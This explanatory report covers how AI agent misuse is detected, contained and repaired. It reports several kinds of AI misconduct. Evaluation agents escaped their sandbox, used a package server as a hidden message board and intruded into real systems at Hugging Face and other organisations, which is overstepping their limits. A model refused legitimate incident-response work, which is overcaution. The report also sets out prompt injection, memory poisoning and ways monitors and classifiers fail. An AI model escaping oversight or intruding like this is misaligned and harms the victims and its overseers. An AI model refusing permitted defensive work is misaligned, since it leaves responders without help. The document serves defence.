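An operator can reduce false alarms by exempting low-risk actions from the check. Auto mode does this for actions that only read information and for edits to files inside the user's project, which Anthropic considers easy to review and undo. The check then misses any dangerous action in an exempt category.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up or restart things on simulated company systems, such as cancelling old computing jobs. Many requests were vague about which items the user meant, and forbidden items had names similar to permitted ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 targeted items it had no permission to touch, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 (81%).

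Part of the gap arises because the classifier did not examine edits to project files. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes this way, and 51 of these were unsafe. It often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items because the usual command was unavailable. But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions (70%) that it did examine, and it blocked 32% of the safe ones.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues designed their cases to be ambiguous and say that their result should not be compared directly with the 17%, which came from real work. Anthropic's cases may also have been easier than average, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which excluded any overreach that nobody noticed.

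In both tests, the classifier had difficulty determining what the user had agreed to. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Ji and colleagues deliberately created this kind of uncertainty. They found that the classifier missed more unsafe actions aimed at a single named item than at a broad group, though the mix of tasks accounts for some of that difference.

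One task, deleting old stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would fall from 81% to 64%. The test used one model and simulated tools. Another model did most of the scoring and agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 sampled cases. The results don't predict how often auto mode fails in normal use, but they show that a user who makes ambiguous requests and keeps important records in project files should not rely on the 17% figure.

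Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two-week test that preceded this change, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. With the extra information, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The extra information supplies some of the context that Ji and colleagues found lacking, but nobody has published a repeat of their test on the new version.

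### Classifiers compared with people

A classifier that misses many attacks may still be better than the person it replaces. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved.

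The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers became less careful as a session went on, blocking about 17% early in the session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

People blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired reviewer who has to approve everything is therefore a weak backup, though one who sees only a few unusual requests might do better.

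The study's design probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands in important work. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study shows little about differences between individuals. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier performs worst when permission is unclear. The comparison includes no false positive rate for the testers or the classifier, and a detector that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product and published the study to justify a new default. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap could be much smaller among engineers protecting their own systems.

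Data from real use gives some support for auto mode. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also reports that no prompt injection succeeded in an outside test of three Claude models running in auto mode. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the agent is changing important live systems.

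### Patterns across accounts

Checking one conversation at a time works badly against someone who is copying a model by training another on its answers, because each request can be ordinary. This kind of training is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude this way. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

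| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which thousands of genuine customers might send. The prompt became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic used internet addresses and other details of the requests to connect each campaign to a company, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own services.

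Detection is difficult mainly because legitimate customers produce similar patterns. A popular app may send the same standing instructions to Claude millions of times a day, and a university may have hundreds of accounts behind one internet address. Payment records and timing help separate these cases, but the copiers mixed their requests with unrelated traffic and bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Shutting down individual accounts therefore does little unless the provider can identify the whole network.

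Anthropic has published neither the underlying records nor its detectors' error rates, so outsiders cannot check the attributions or estimate how many campaigns it missed. It also has an interest in making the accusation, since it used the campaigns in the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The accusation has some support from a competitor, OpenAI, which told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security.

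Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not say how long the campaign had been running before it was detected.

### Who notices first

An operator's own monitoring does not always detect an attack first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for a limited number of companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's report came about two weeks after the announcement (Hackread,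 *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*), and the group still had access at that point (Fortune, 2026).

A group of unauthorized users, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, reached Claude Mythos through a supplier's systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they kept to harmless tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. A classifier for hacking requests would not have flagged these tasks. The useful evidence would have been in account and network records, such as a contractor's login being used by several people or from unexpected places.

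Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access", which suggests that it learned of the access from outside, although its own monitoring may have detected it separately. The public record shows that the group kept its access for about two weeks, but not when Anthropic detected it.

Victims may not notice an attack. During security tests earlier in 2026, Claude models that were supposed to be working in a simulation got into the real systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic was able to reach had not detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company found the incidents by searching its old test records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, not through an alert.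 The earliest of the three dated from April, so at least one went unrecognised for about three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that was found only in August, about seven months later. No outside attacker was involved in these four cases, but detecting them required the same kind of monitoring as detecting an attack.

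| Event | How it came to light | Time from start to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's copying of Claude | Anthropic's detection work | Not published, but the campaign was still active |
| Access to Mythos Preview | The press made it public | At most about two weeks |
| Claude in three organisations' systems | Anthropic's search of old records, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
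| The fourth such incident | A further search by Anthropic | About seven months |

Outside researchers find vulnerabilities, such as the unchecked file edits that Ji and colleagues found, more often than attacks in progress. They can test a product, but they rarely have access to the private logs that would show whether anyone has already exploited a vulnerability.

These cases are too few to show a typical time to detect. A longer list would still be biased, because it could include only incidents that someone has found, and those that stay hidden longest would be missing from the average. Better searches of old records can even make a company's average look worse, as happened to Anthropic with the January incident.

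## Containing an attack and repairing the system

An operator can often contain an attack without understanding it. For example, they can stop a hijacked email assistant from sending mail even if they don't yet know which message hijacked it. Repair usually takes longer, because the operator has to find everything the attack changed and check that similar attacks no longer work.

### Limits set in advance

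Some limits reduce the damage from an attack even if nobody has noticed it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends several.

| Limit | How it works | Effect during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Few permissions | The agent gets only the tools and files its job requires | A hijacked assistant without a payment tool cannot pay anyone |
| Isolated execution | The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with caps on time and memory | Damage stays in a workspace that the operator can throw away |
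| Blocked outbound traffic | The network refuses every destination that is not on an approved list | The attacker has few ways to get stolen data out |
| Short-lived credentials | The agent fetches an access key when it needs one, and the key soon expires | A stolen key stops working without anyone's help |
| Approval for irreversible acts | A person must confirm payments, deletions and similar actions | The attacker also has to fool a person |
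| Quotas | Software caps the number or cost of actions in a given time | Harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice |

These limits work only if software outside the model enforces them. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to delete files is much weaker, because the agent may follow an attacker's text instead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes research on AgentWorm, an experimental attack that spreads between agents through messages. A written warning to the agents lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while a sandbox prevented the full chain of infection. None of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

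Operators have reasons to leave such protections off. Dehghantanha warns that tight restrictions block legitimate work, and approvals slow the agent down. Matsuoka expects operators to disable or bypass a control that blocks most ordinary tasks.

Without limits on what tokens and agents can do, an operator may have to rely on luck to contain an attack. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to plant an instruction in an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. The instruction told users' agents to delete local files and cloud resources. According to Matsuoka, a syntax error kept the instruction from running, and Amazon revoked the token, removed the instruction and released a new version. If it had run, the damage would have depended on what each agent had permission to delete. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, by contrast, controls blocked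 the intruding agent's attempt to trigger automated software builds.

### The order of action during an attack

Matsuoka and Dehghantanha recommend broadly the same sequence for a hijacked agent:

1. Take away its ability to act. Revoke its credentials, cut its network access and pause any tool that can send, pay or delete.
2. Stop the attack from spreading. Freeze writes to memory, turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation between agents, and make shared storage read-only.
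3. Save the evidence, including the agent's memory, its conversations, the documents it retrieved and the contents of its sandbox.
4. Look for other agents, accounts and machines that the attack has reached.
5. Remove the cause and rebuild whatever the attack changed.
6. Give back access a little at a time.

Responders save evidence after cutting off access, because copying takes time and the attack would continue during it. They do this before any cleaning because deletion can destroy the only record of what happened. For example, if an analyst deletes the hostile email first, nobody can search other inboxes for the same text. Restarting an agent may also erase the conversation it was working from.

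A jailbreak needs different measures, because the model's answer may itself be harmful and there may be no tool to disconnect. The provider can block the known prompt, suspend the user's account, tighten a filter, or switch off the affected feature or the whole model. Microsoft advises having at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within an hour of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet know the cause. Dehghantanha also recommends practising emergency shutdowns regularly, because an untested switch may fail when someone needs it.

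### The cost of stopping for a false alarm

Most alerts are false, so an operator who shuts down the service at every alert will mostly interrupt ordinary work. Whether to stop at once depends on how likely the alert is to be real, and on how much harm would come from stopping for a false alert or failing to stop for a real one.

Suppose that switching off a company's email assistants costs $2,000 an hour in lost work, a real attack does $10,000 of damage an hour, and checking an alert takes one hour. If the alert has probability p of being real, waiting for the check costs an expected 10,000p. Stopping immediately wastes an expected 2,000(1 − p). Stopping is cheaper if

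10,000p > 2,000(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 1/6, or about 17%. If only 2% of alerts are real, as in the earlier calculation for Claude Code's auto mode, the company should not shut down every assistant each time.

The operator can still pause just the assistant that caused the alert. If that costs $20 an hour, pausing is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.2%. The operator can therefore take small measures on weak evidence and larger ones as the evidence gets stronger. Dehghantanha suggests intermediate steps, such as letting the agent propose actions without carrying them out, or requiring a person to approve each one. However, a small measure may miss part of an attack that has already spread.

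### An invented example, hour by hour

A company gives each of its 200 employees an email assistant that reads and sends mail and saves notes to its memory. Some notes go into a shared store that colleagues' assistants can read. The assistants cannot make payments, and each can send at most 20 emails an hour to outside addresses.

On Friday afternoon, an accounts clerk's AI assistant reads an email that contains hidden instructions. The assistant saves a note that the company now archives its invoices at an outside address, and nothing else happens until Monday.

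| Time | What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The clerk asks the assistant to file some invoices, and it starts emailing them to the attacker | Nothing yet, though the hourly limit slows the leak |
| 09:20 | A detector flags attachments going to an unfamiliar address | The alert waits in a queue |
| 09:40 | An analyst sees that the clerk did not ask for these emails; 14 invoices have gone | The analyst stops this assistant from sending and revokes its mail credentials |
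| 09:50 | The leak from this assistant has stopped | The analyst copies its memory, conversations and sent messages |
| 10:30 | The analyst traces the note to Friday's email and finds that email in six other inboxes; a second assistant has used the shared note to leak five invoices | The company stops all assistants from sending and freezes their memories |
| 12:00 | Staff identify the 19 leaked invoices | The company warns the suppliers whose bank details they contain |
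| 14:00 | The evidence is safe | Staff delete the email from all seven inboxes and rebuild the memories without notes taken from outside messages |
| 16:00 | The assistants are still offline | Developers revise the assistants' standing instructions and write ordinary code that blocks attachments to unapproved addresses |
| 17:00 | On an isolated copy with fake invoices, the original email fails, but 2 of 30 variants still get the assistant to try to send | The new code blocks both attempts |
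| Tuesday 09:00 | No further leaks have appeared | Ten employees get the sending function back |
| Thursday 09:00 | The trial has gone well | Everyone else gets it back, and analysts keep watching for two weeks |

The narrow response at 09:40 left the second assistant running until 10:30. Stopping every assistant then might have saved some or all of the second assistant's five invoices, but the analyst did not yet know that the note had spread.

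Deleting the hostile email first would not have stopped the leak, because the instruction was already in memory. Restoring Sunday night's backup would have failed for the same reason. If the developers had tested only the original email, they would have concluded that the new instructions were enough.

### AIR, an agent that handles its own incidents

The company took 40 minutes to contain the first leak, partly because a person had to read the alert. *AIR* (Agent Incident Response; Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes software that has the agent itself respond to an incident.

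Each AIR rule has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes a harmful outcome in plain language, and a remedy with instructions for stopping the harm and restoring a safe state. Each time the agent uses a tool, AIR selects the rules for that tool, and the agent compares their checks with recent events and the current state of its environment. If a check matches, the agent carries out the remedy and AIR ends the original task. The agent then writes a new rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. If it later proposes a similar plan, AIR blocks the plan before any tool runs.

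For example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR's check identifies the copy, and the agent deletes it and looks for others. The new rule blocks future plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation, and one operated a web browser. The researchers gave them risky tasks from existing collections and counted an incident only if the agent did something harmful. People judged whether each incident had happened and whether the response had worked.

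| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Contained and recovered | Repeat prevented by a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 reversible ones | 535 (94%) |
| Household simulation | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

AIR could not undo most of the coding incidents. Xiao and colleagues classed 445 of the 567 as irreversible, including those in which the agent deleted files or posted sensitive ones online. The agent needs limits set in advance to prevent such acts.

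When the researchers removed the written remedies and left the agent to work out its own response, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household simulation and from 98% to 77% in the browser. These figures count only detected incidents. The household result comes from a separate comparison, so it differs slightly from the one in the table.

AIR usually acted within a minute. The check took 7 to 12 seconds on average and the remedy another 11 to 26 seconds, depending on the agent. Writing the new rule took 36 to 94 seconds. The checks also raised the time per harmless task from 27 to 40 seconds in the household simulation and from 65 to 91 seconds in the browser. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent to reduce the delay.

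AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but this is a small sample. If its real false positive rate were 3%, it would still raise no alarms in 85 tasks about 8% of the time. The browser agent also failed to complete 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for unrelated reasons, so AIR was tested on less normal activity than 85 completed tasks would have provided.

The detection rates probably overstate AIR's performance too, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand to match the risk categories in the tests. With rules written by GPT-5, which had also been shown examples of the risky tasks, AIR detected 85% of incidents for the coding agent, 96% in the household simulation and 89% in the browser. An unfamiliar attack might not match any of the rules.

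A larger weakness is that AIR relies on the agent that caused the incident to recognise and repair it. An attacker who has hijacked the agent may be able to influence that judgement, and the tests did not include an attacker trying to defeat AIR. Matsuoka argues that when the model or the text it reads may be compromised, an operator can rely only on outside controls and recovery. AIR's remedies can also destroy evidence. Its example rule for a phishing email has the agent delete the message, with no step for saving a copy. An operator could avoid both problems by letting AIR request a pause from separate software that also saves the evidence.

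### Why replacing the model may not be enough

An agent depends on many stored files besides its model, and an attacker can leave instructions in any of them. In May 2026, malicious software called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. According to Matsuoka, it added commands to the settings files of coding agents and code editors. The commands ran at the start of a session, stole credentials and copied themselves into other projects. Replacing the model or clearing the conversation would not have removed them.

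Poisoned memories can last in the same way. In one experiment that Matsuoka reviews, researchers hid false memories in documents, and one model saved them in up to 99.8% of attempts. When an agent later retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests.

Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding each store from a protected source known to be clean. The method depends on the kind of store.

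| Store | What may remain after an attack | How to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | False notes, such as a changed bank account | Recreate it from records of where each note came from, leaving out untrusted sources |
| Document search index | Passages from a planted document | Remove the document and index the checked originals again |
| Summaries and saved examples of past tasks | Conclusions drawn from false material | Delete them and generate new ones from clean records |
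| Plug-ins and tool descriptions | Hidden instructions or malicious code | Reinstall approved versions and check their digital fingerprints |
| Startup files and automatic commands | Commands that run at every start | List every one and compare it with the approved configuration |
| Credentials | Keys that the attacker has copied | Cancel them and issue new ones |

An ordinary backup is safe only if it predates the attack, and the operator may not know when the attack began. Restoring a month-old backup might remove the poisoned notes along with a month of useful ones. If the system has recorded the source of every note, the operator can delete just the notes that came from the hostile email and anything later derived from them. Dehghantanha recommends keeping every past version of stored documents, but points out that this cannot stop someone from adding a false document in the first place.

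The agent can also be reinfected after a successful repair. If agents share memories, an infected agent that staff have missed may copy the false note back to the others. Matsuoka advises keeping synchronisation off until every agent is clean. At least one backup should be out of the agents' reach, since an attacker may use a hijacked agent to delete or alter the backups.

Clearing the memory will not help if someone has trained a backdoor into the model itself, so that it misbehaves only when a certain trigger appears. Matsuoka reports that a scanner developed at Microsoft identified 36 of 41 deliberately backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner was less reliable on backdoors whose output varied, and it does not examine memory or tools. Further safety training may leave a backdoor in place, so the safer repair is to install a version of the model from before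 the tampering.

Matsuoka derived these recommendations from how the attacks work and did not test them in an experiment. Rebuilding everything after every prompt injection would be excessive. If the logs show that an agent could not save anything during the attack, its operator can keep the agent's existing memory.

### Rapid Response and later filters

After a jailbreak, developers can retrain the model, but a separate filter is quicker to update. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed training such a filter on a handful of successful jailbreaks soon after the developer discovers them.

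The method has a language model summarise how an observed jailbreak works and write similar prompts that ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 of these prompts for each of six jailbreak strategies. They then trained a filter on the observed jailbreaks, the generated prompts and harmless questions from real users, and adjusted its threshold to keep its refusal rate about the same as before.

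The researchers tested the filter in front of three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open models. After seeing one example of each strategy, the filter reduced the average success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. Against variants it had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%. Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly, but the training and test questions came from the same collection, so the increase might be larger for other questions.

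Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, but a jailbreak that nobody notices provides no example to train on. They also fixed their variants in advance, so the test did not cover attackers who adapt to the new filter.

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, later used a similar method in a commercial filter, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half harmful and half harmless, and the system keeps mainly those that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. It trains a new filter on these and the material from earlier threats.

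An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time but not the time before anyone notices the threat. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice.

The new filter has to pass two tests before release, both using the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

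F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful conversations that the filter flags. The filter must score at least 95% on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may not fall by more than five percentage points.

Measuring both kinds of error showed that the original filter missed many prohibited requests in one category and flagged many harmless ones in another. It caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, a newly restricted category. It caught 97% of jailbreaks that use role-play, but also flagged 67% of harmless role-play. After the updates, it caught 99% of the gambling requests and 98% of the role-play attacks, and flagged less than 2% of the harmless conversations in each test. Ming and colleagues also tested the final filter on three published attacks that were not in the training material, and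 it scored between 92% and 97%. The developer ran these tests itself, and the system so far handles only single questions or exchanges.

Automatic retraining gives attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can contaminate the training data that Rapid Response generates, which can make the filter block harmless messages or let jailbreaks through. According to the paper, Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its ASL-3 safeguards, which are its protections for models that might help someone make, for example, biological weapons. Ming and colleagues involved a person at the start of each update partly to make such poisoning harder, but they did not test how well this works.

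### Testing a repair on variants

A repair that stops the reported attack may do little against a slightly different one. Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that searches text for patterns. It did well on new attacks that used the same strategies as the reported ones, but lost much more of its effectiveness on unseen variants than the trained filter did. A developer who tested only attacks that used those strategies could easily have overestimated the filter.

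Microsoft divides repair into stages. In the first hour, staff block the known harmful inputs, though Microsoft regards lists of blocked inputs as an emergency measure only. Within 24 hours, they extend the protection to related variants, using software to look for common patterns. Over the following days or weeks, they correct the underlying classifier, model or system.

The number of variants tested matters too. If the developer tries variants independently, 30 failed attacks in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. These bounds are optimistic because real attackers choose variants that the developer did not think of.

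The tests should include harmless inputs that resemble the attack, since a filter can stop every variant by blocking the whole subject. For the email assistant, these might be ordinary requests to send an invoice to an approved accountant. Dehghantanha recommends adding each incident to a permanent set of tests and periodically changing some hidden variants, so that developers do not build a system that passes only the tests they know.

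### AI agents as incident responders

Operators increasingly use AI agents to investigate attacks, including those on ordinary computers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 23 language models do this work in *SecRespond*. The researchers set up ten cloud servers, attacked them and saved a copy of each disk. In some attacks, for example, they guessed a weak password, and in another they planted a malicious software package.

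Each model received the disk copy along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to explain the intrusion, list the server's weaknesses and write a repair plan. The alerts covered only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions, so the model had to find the rest on the disk.

Security experts broke the task into 280 checkpoints. For each one, three language models scored whether the agent found the problem and explained it with evidence (detection) and whether its proposed repair was correct and complete (planning). Their scores agreed closely with a human expert's on a sample of 60 checkpoints.

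| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, and none found and fixed everything on any server. The agents often proposed a sensible first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left out later steps, such as replacing stolen passwords. They also tended to miss the hidden changes that let an attacker return after a restart, scoring 58.8% on average for detecting these, compared with 75.4% for the attacker's programs, files and connections.

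Wang and colleagues found that the agents rarely recommended checking whether a repair had worked or whether the server's normal services were still running. An operator who followed a plan without these checks could put a server back into use while the attacker still had access.

Written procedures from an experienced response team helped the agents that received them, even though the procedures gave only general instructions and no facts about the ten servers. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's score for detecting ways the attacker could get back in rose from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection scores fell by 11 and 12 percentage points on two servers, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had completed the listed steps.

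The agents still did much better than a conventional disk scanner, which scored 2.1% on hidden ways back in. They wrote repair plans but did not carry them out, so the scores do not measure how often an agent would damage a working system during a repair. The study dates from July 2026, and newer models may do better. None of the ten servers was an AI system, so the agents did not have to repair a poisoned memory or document index.

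Claude Opus 4.7's average covers only nine servers because the model refused every time to investigate another server, which was attacked through a malicious software package. Its safety training apparently led it to treat the work as dangerous. A response team relying on this model alone would have had no report on that server.

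## A case: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was dealing with what the US agencies' guidance calls a control incident, while Hugging Face was dealing with an attack by an unknown intruder.

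The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. OpenAI meant each running copy, or agent, to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could install software from an internal package server, and they used this server as a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces much of the trouble to 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

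Staff at the two companies saw different parts of what happened. All times are in UTC.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents on the package server | – |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; at about this time an internal team notices forbidden internet access and use of the board | – |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | – |
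| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents control the package server, and take it offline | – |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume on a rebuilt server | – |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new board | – |
| 11 July | – | Agents obtain secrets from a production server, then run their own commands |
| 13 July | – | The security team cuts network access; the last recorded action is at 14:14 |
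| 16 July | – | The company discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A second alert leads staff to stop the tests | – |
| 20 July | Staff connect their investigation to Hugging Face's | The company confirms that the evidence matches |
| 21 July | The company discloses its part | – |

### Detection and investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warning signs from the everyday noise in its security records. Several of these signs together revealed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure does not give the time of the first alert, but the agents first obtained secrets from a production server at 04:38 on 11 July. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging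 Face therefore took at most about 58 hours to detect the intrusion and cut it off.

That is fast for a defender but slow compared with these intruders. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a single server process to administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours. They did most of this over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weak point.

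On 27 July the company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) recommends as a crash course in modern security. It covers about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, according to extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take a person almost 150 hours. Hugging Face instead gave the log to AI agents, which put the events in order, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the days needed with the usual methods.

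The reconstruction depended partly on luck, because the intruder's logs survived on a code sandbox it had used. The reconstruction includes only the actions investigators could recover. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the account, so the two companies' versions are not fully independent.

For this analysis, Hugging Face first tried leading models that were available only through their providers' online services. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can run because its developer has published the weights. It ran the model on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

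Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate one of the servers in the SecRespond test, which suggests that other response teams could have the same problem. Hugging Face advises teams to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It does not see the episode as an argument against safety filters, and a filter that trusted anyone claiming to be an investigator would be easy to abuse. Providers could approve known security teams in advance, but a team in the middle of an incident has no time to apply.

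Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the intruder had used to get in, removed its access and rebuilt the affected machines. It replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the incident to the police. The company did not know whose models were responsible when it took these steps.

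### How OpenAI discovered its part

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible.

Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. The cause was a separate intrusion, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service.

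On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

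If Hugging Face already had that server address on 17 July, the two companies could have found the connection three days earlier by comparing technical traces. OpenAI might then have stopped the tests before agents took over one of its research clusters on 19 July.

### How long detection took

OpenAI's time to detect depends heavily on the starting point used. The table shows the number of days from each of five possible starting points to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July.

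| Starting point | Days to the alert |
|---|---|
| 12 May: first note from one agent to others | 67.8 |
| 26 May: first use of the package server to reach the internet | 53.7 |
| 8 July: agents regain internet access after the rebuild | 11.5 |
| 11 July: agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face | 8.3 |
| 13 July: agents take control of the package server again | 6.1 |

The fairest way to measure the time to detect the break-in at Hugging Face is to count from 11 July, when the agents first obtained something the company meant to protect, to 20 July. The alert on 19 July is too early an end point because it concerned something else and staff did not yet suspect a connection. The time to detect was therefore about nine days. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts the delay at a week, which fits a count from the end of the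 break-in on 13 July.

The nine-day figure makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because the monitoring never detected the break-in itself. Hugging Face had ended the break-in a week before OpenAI learned of its own part in it, and OpenAI found out only because agents had attacked OpenAI too.

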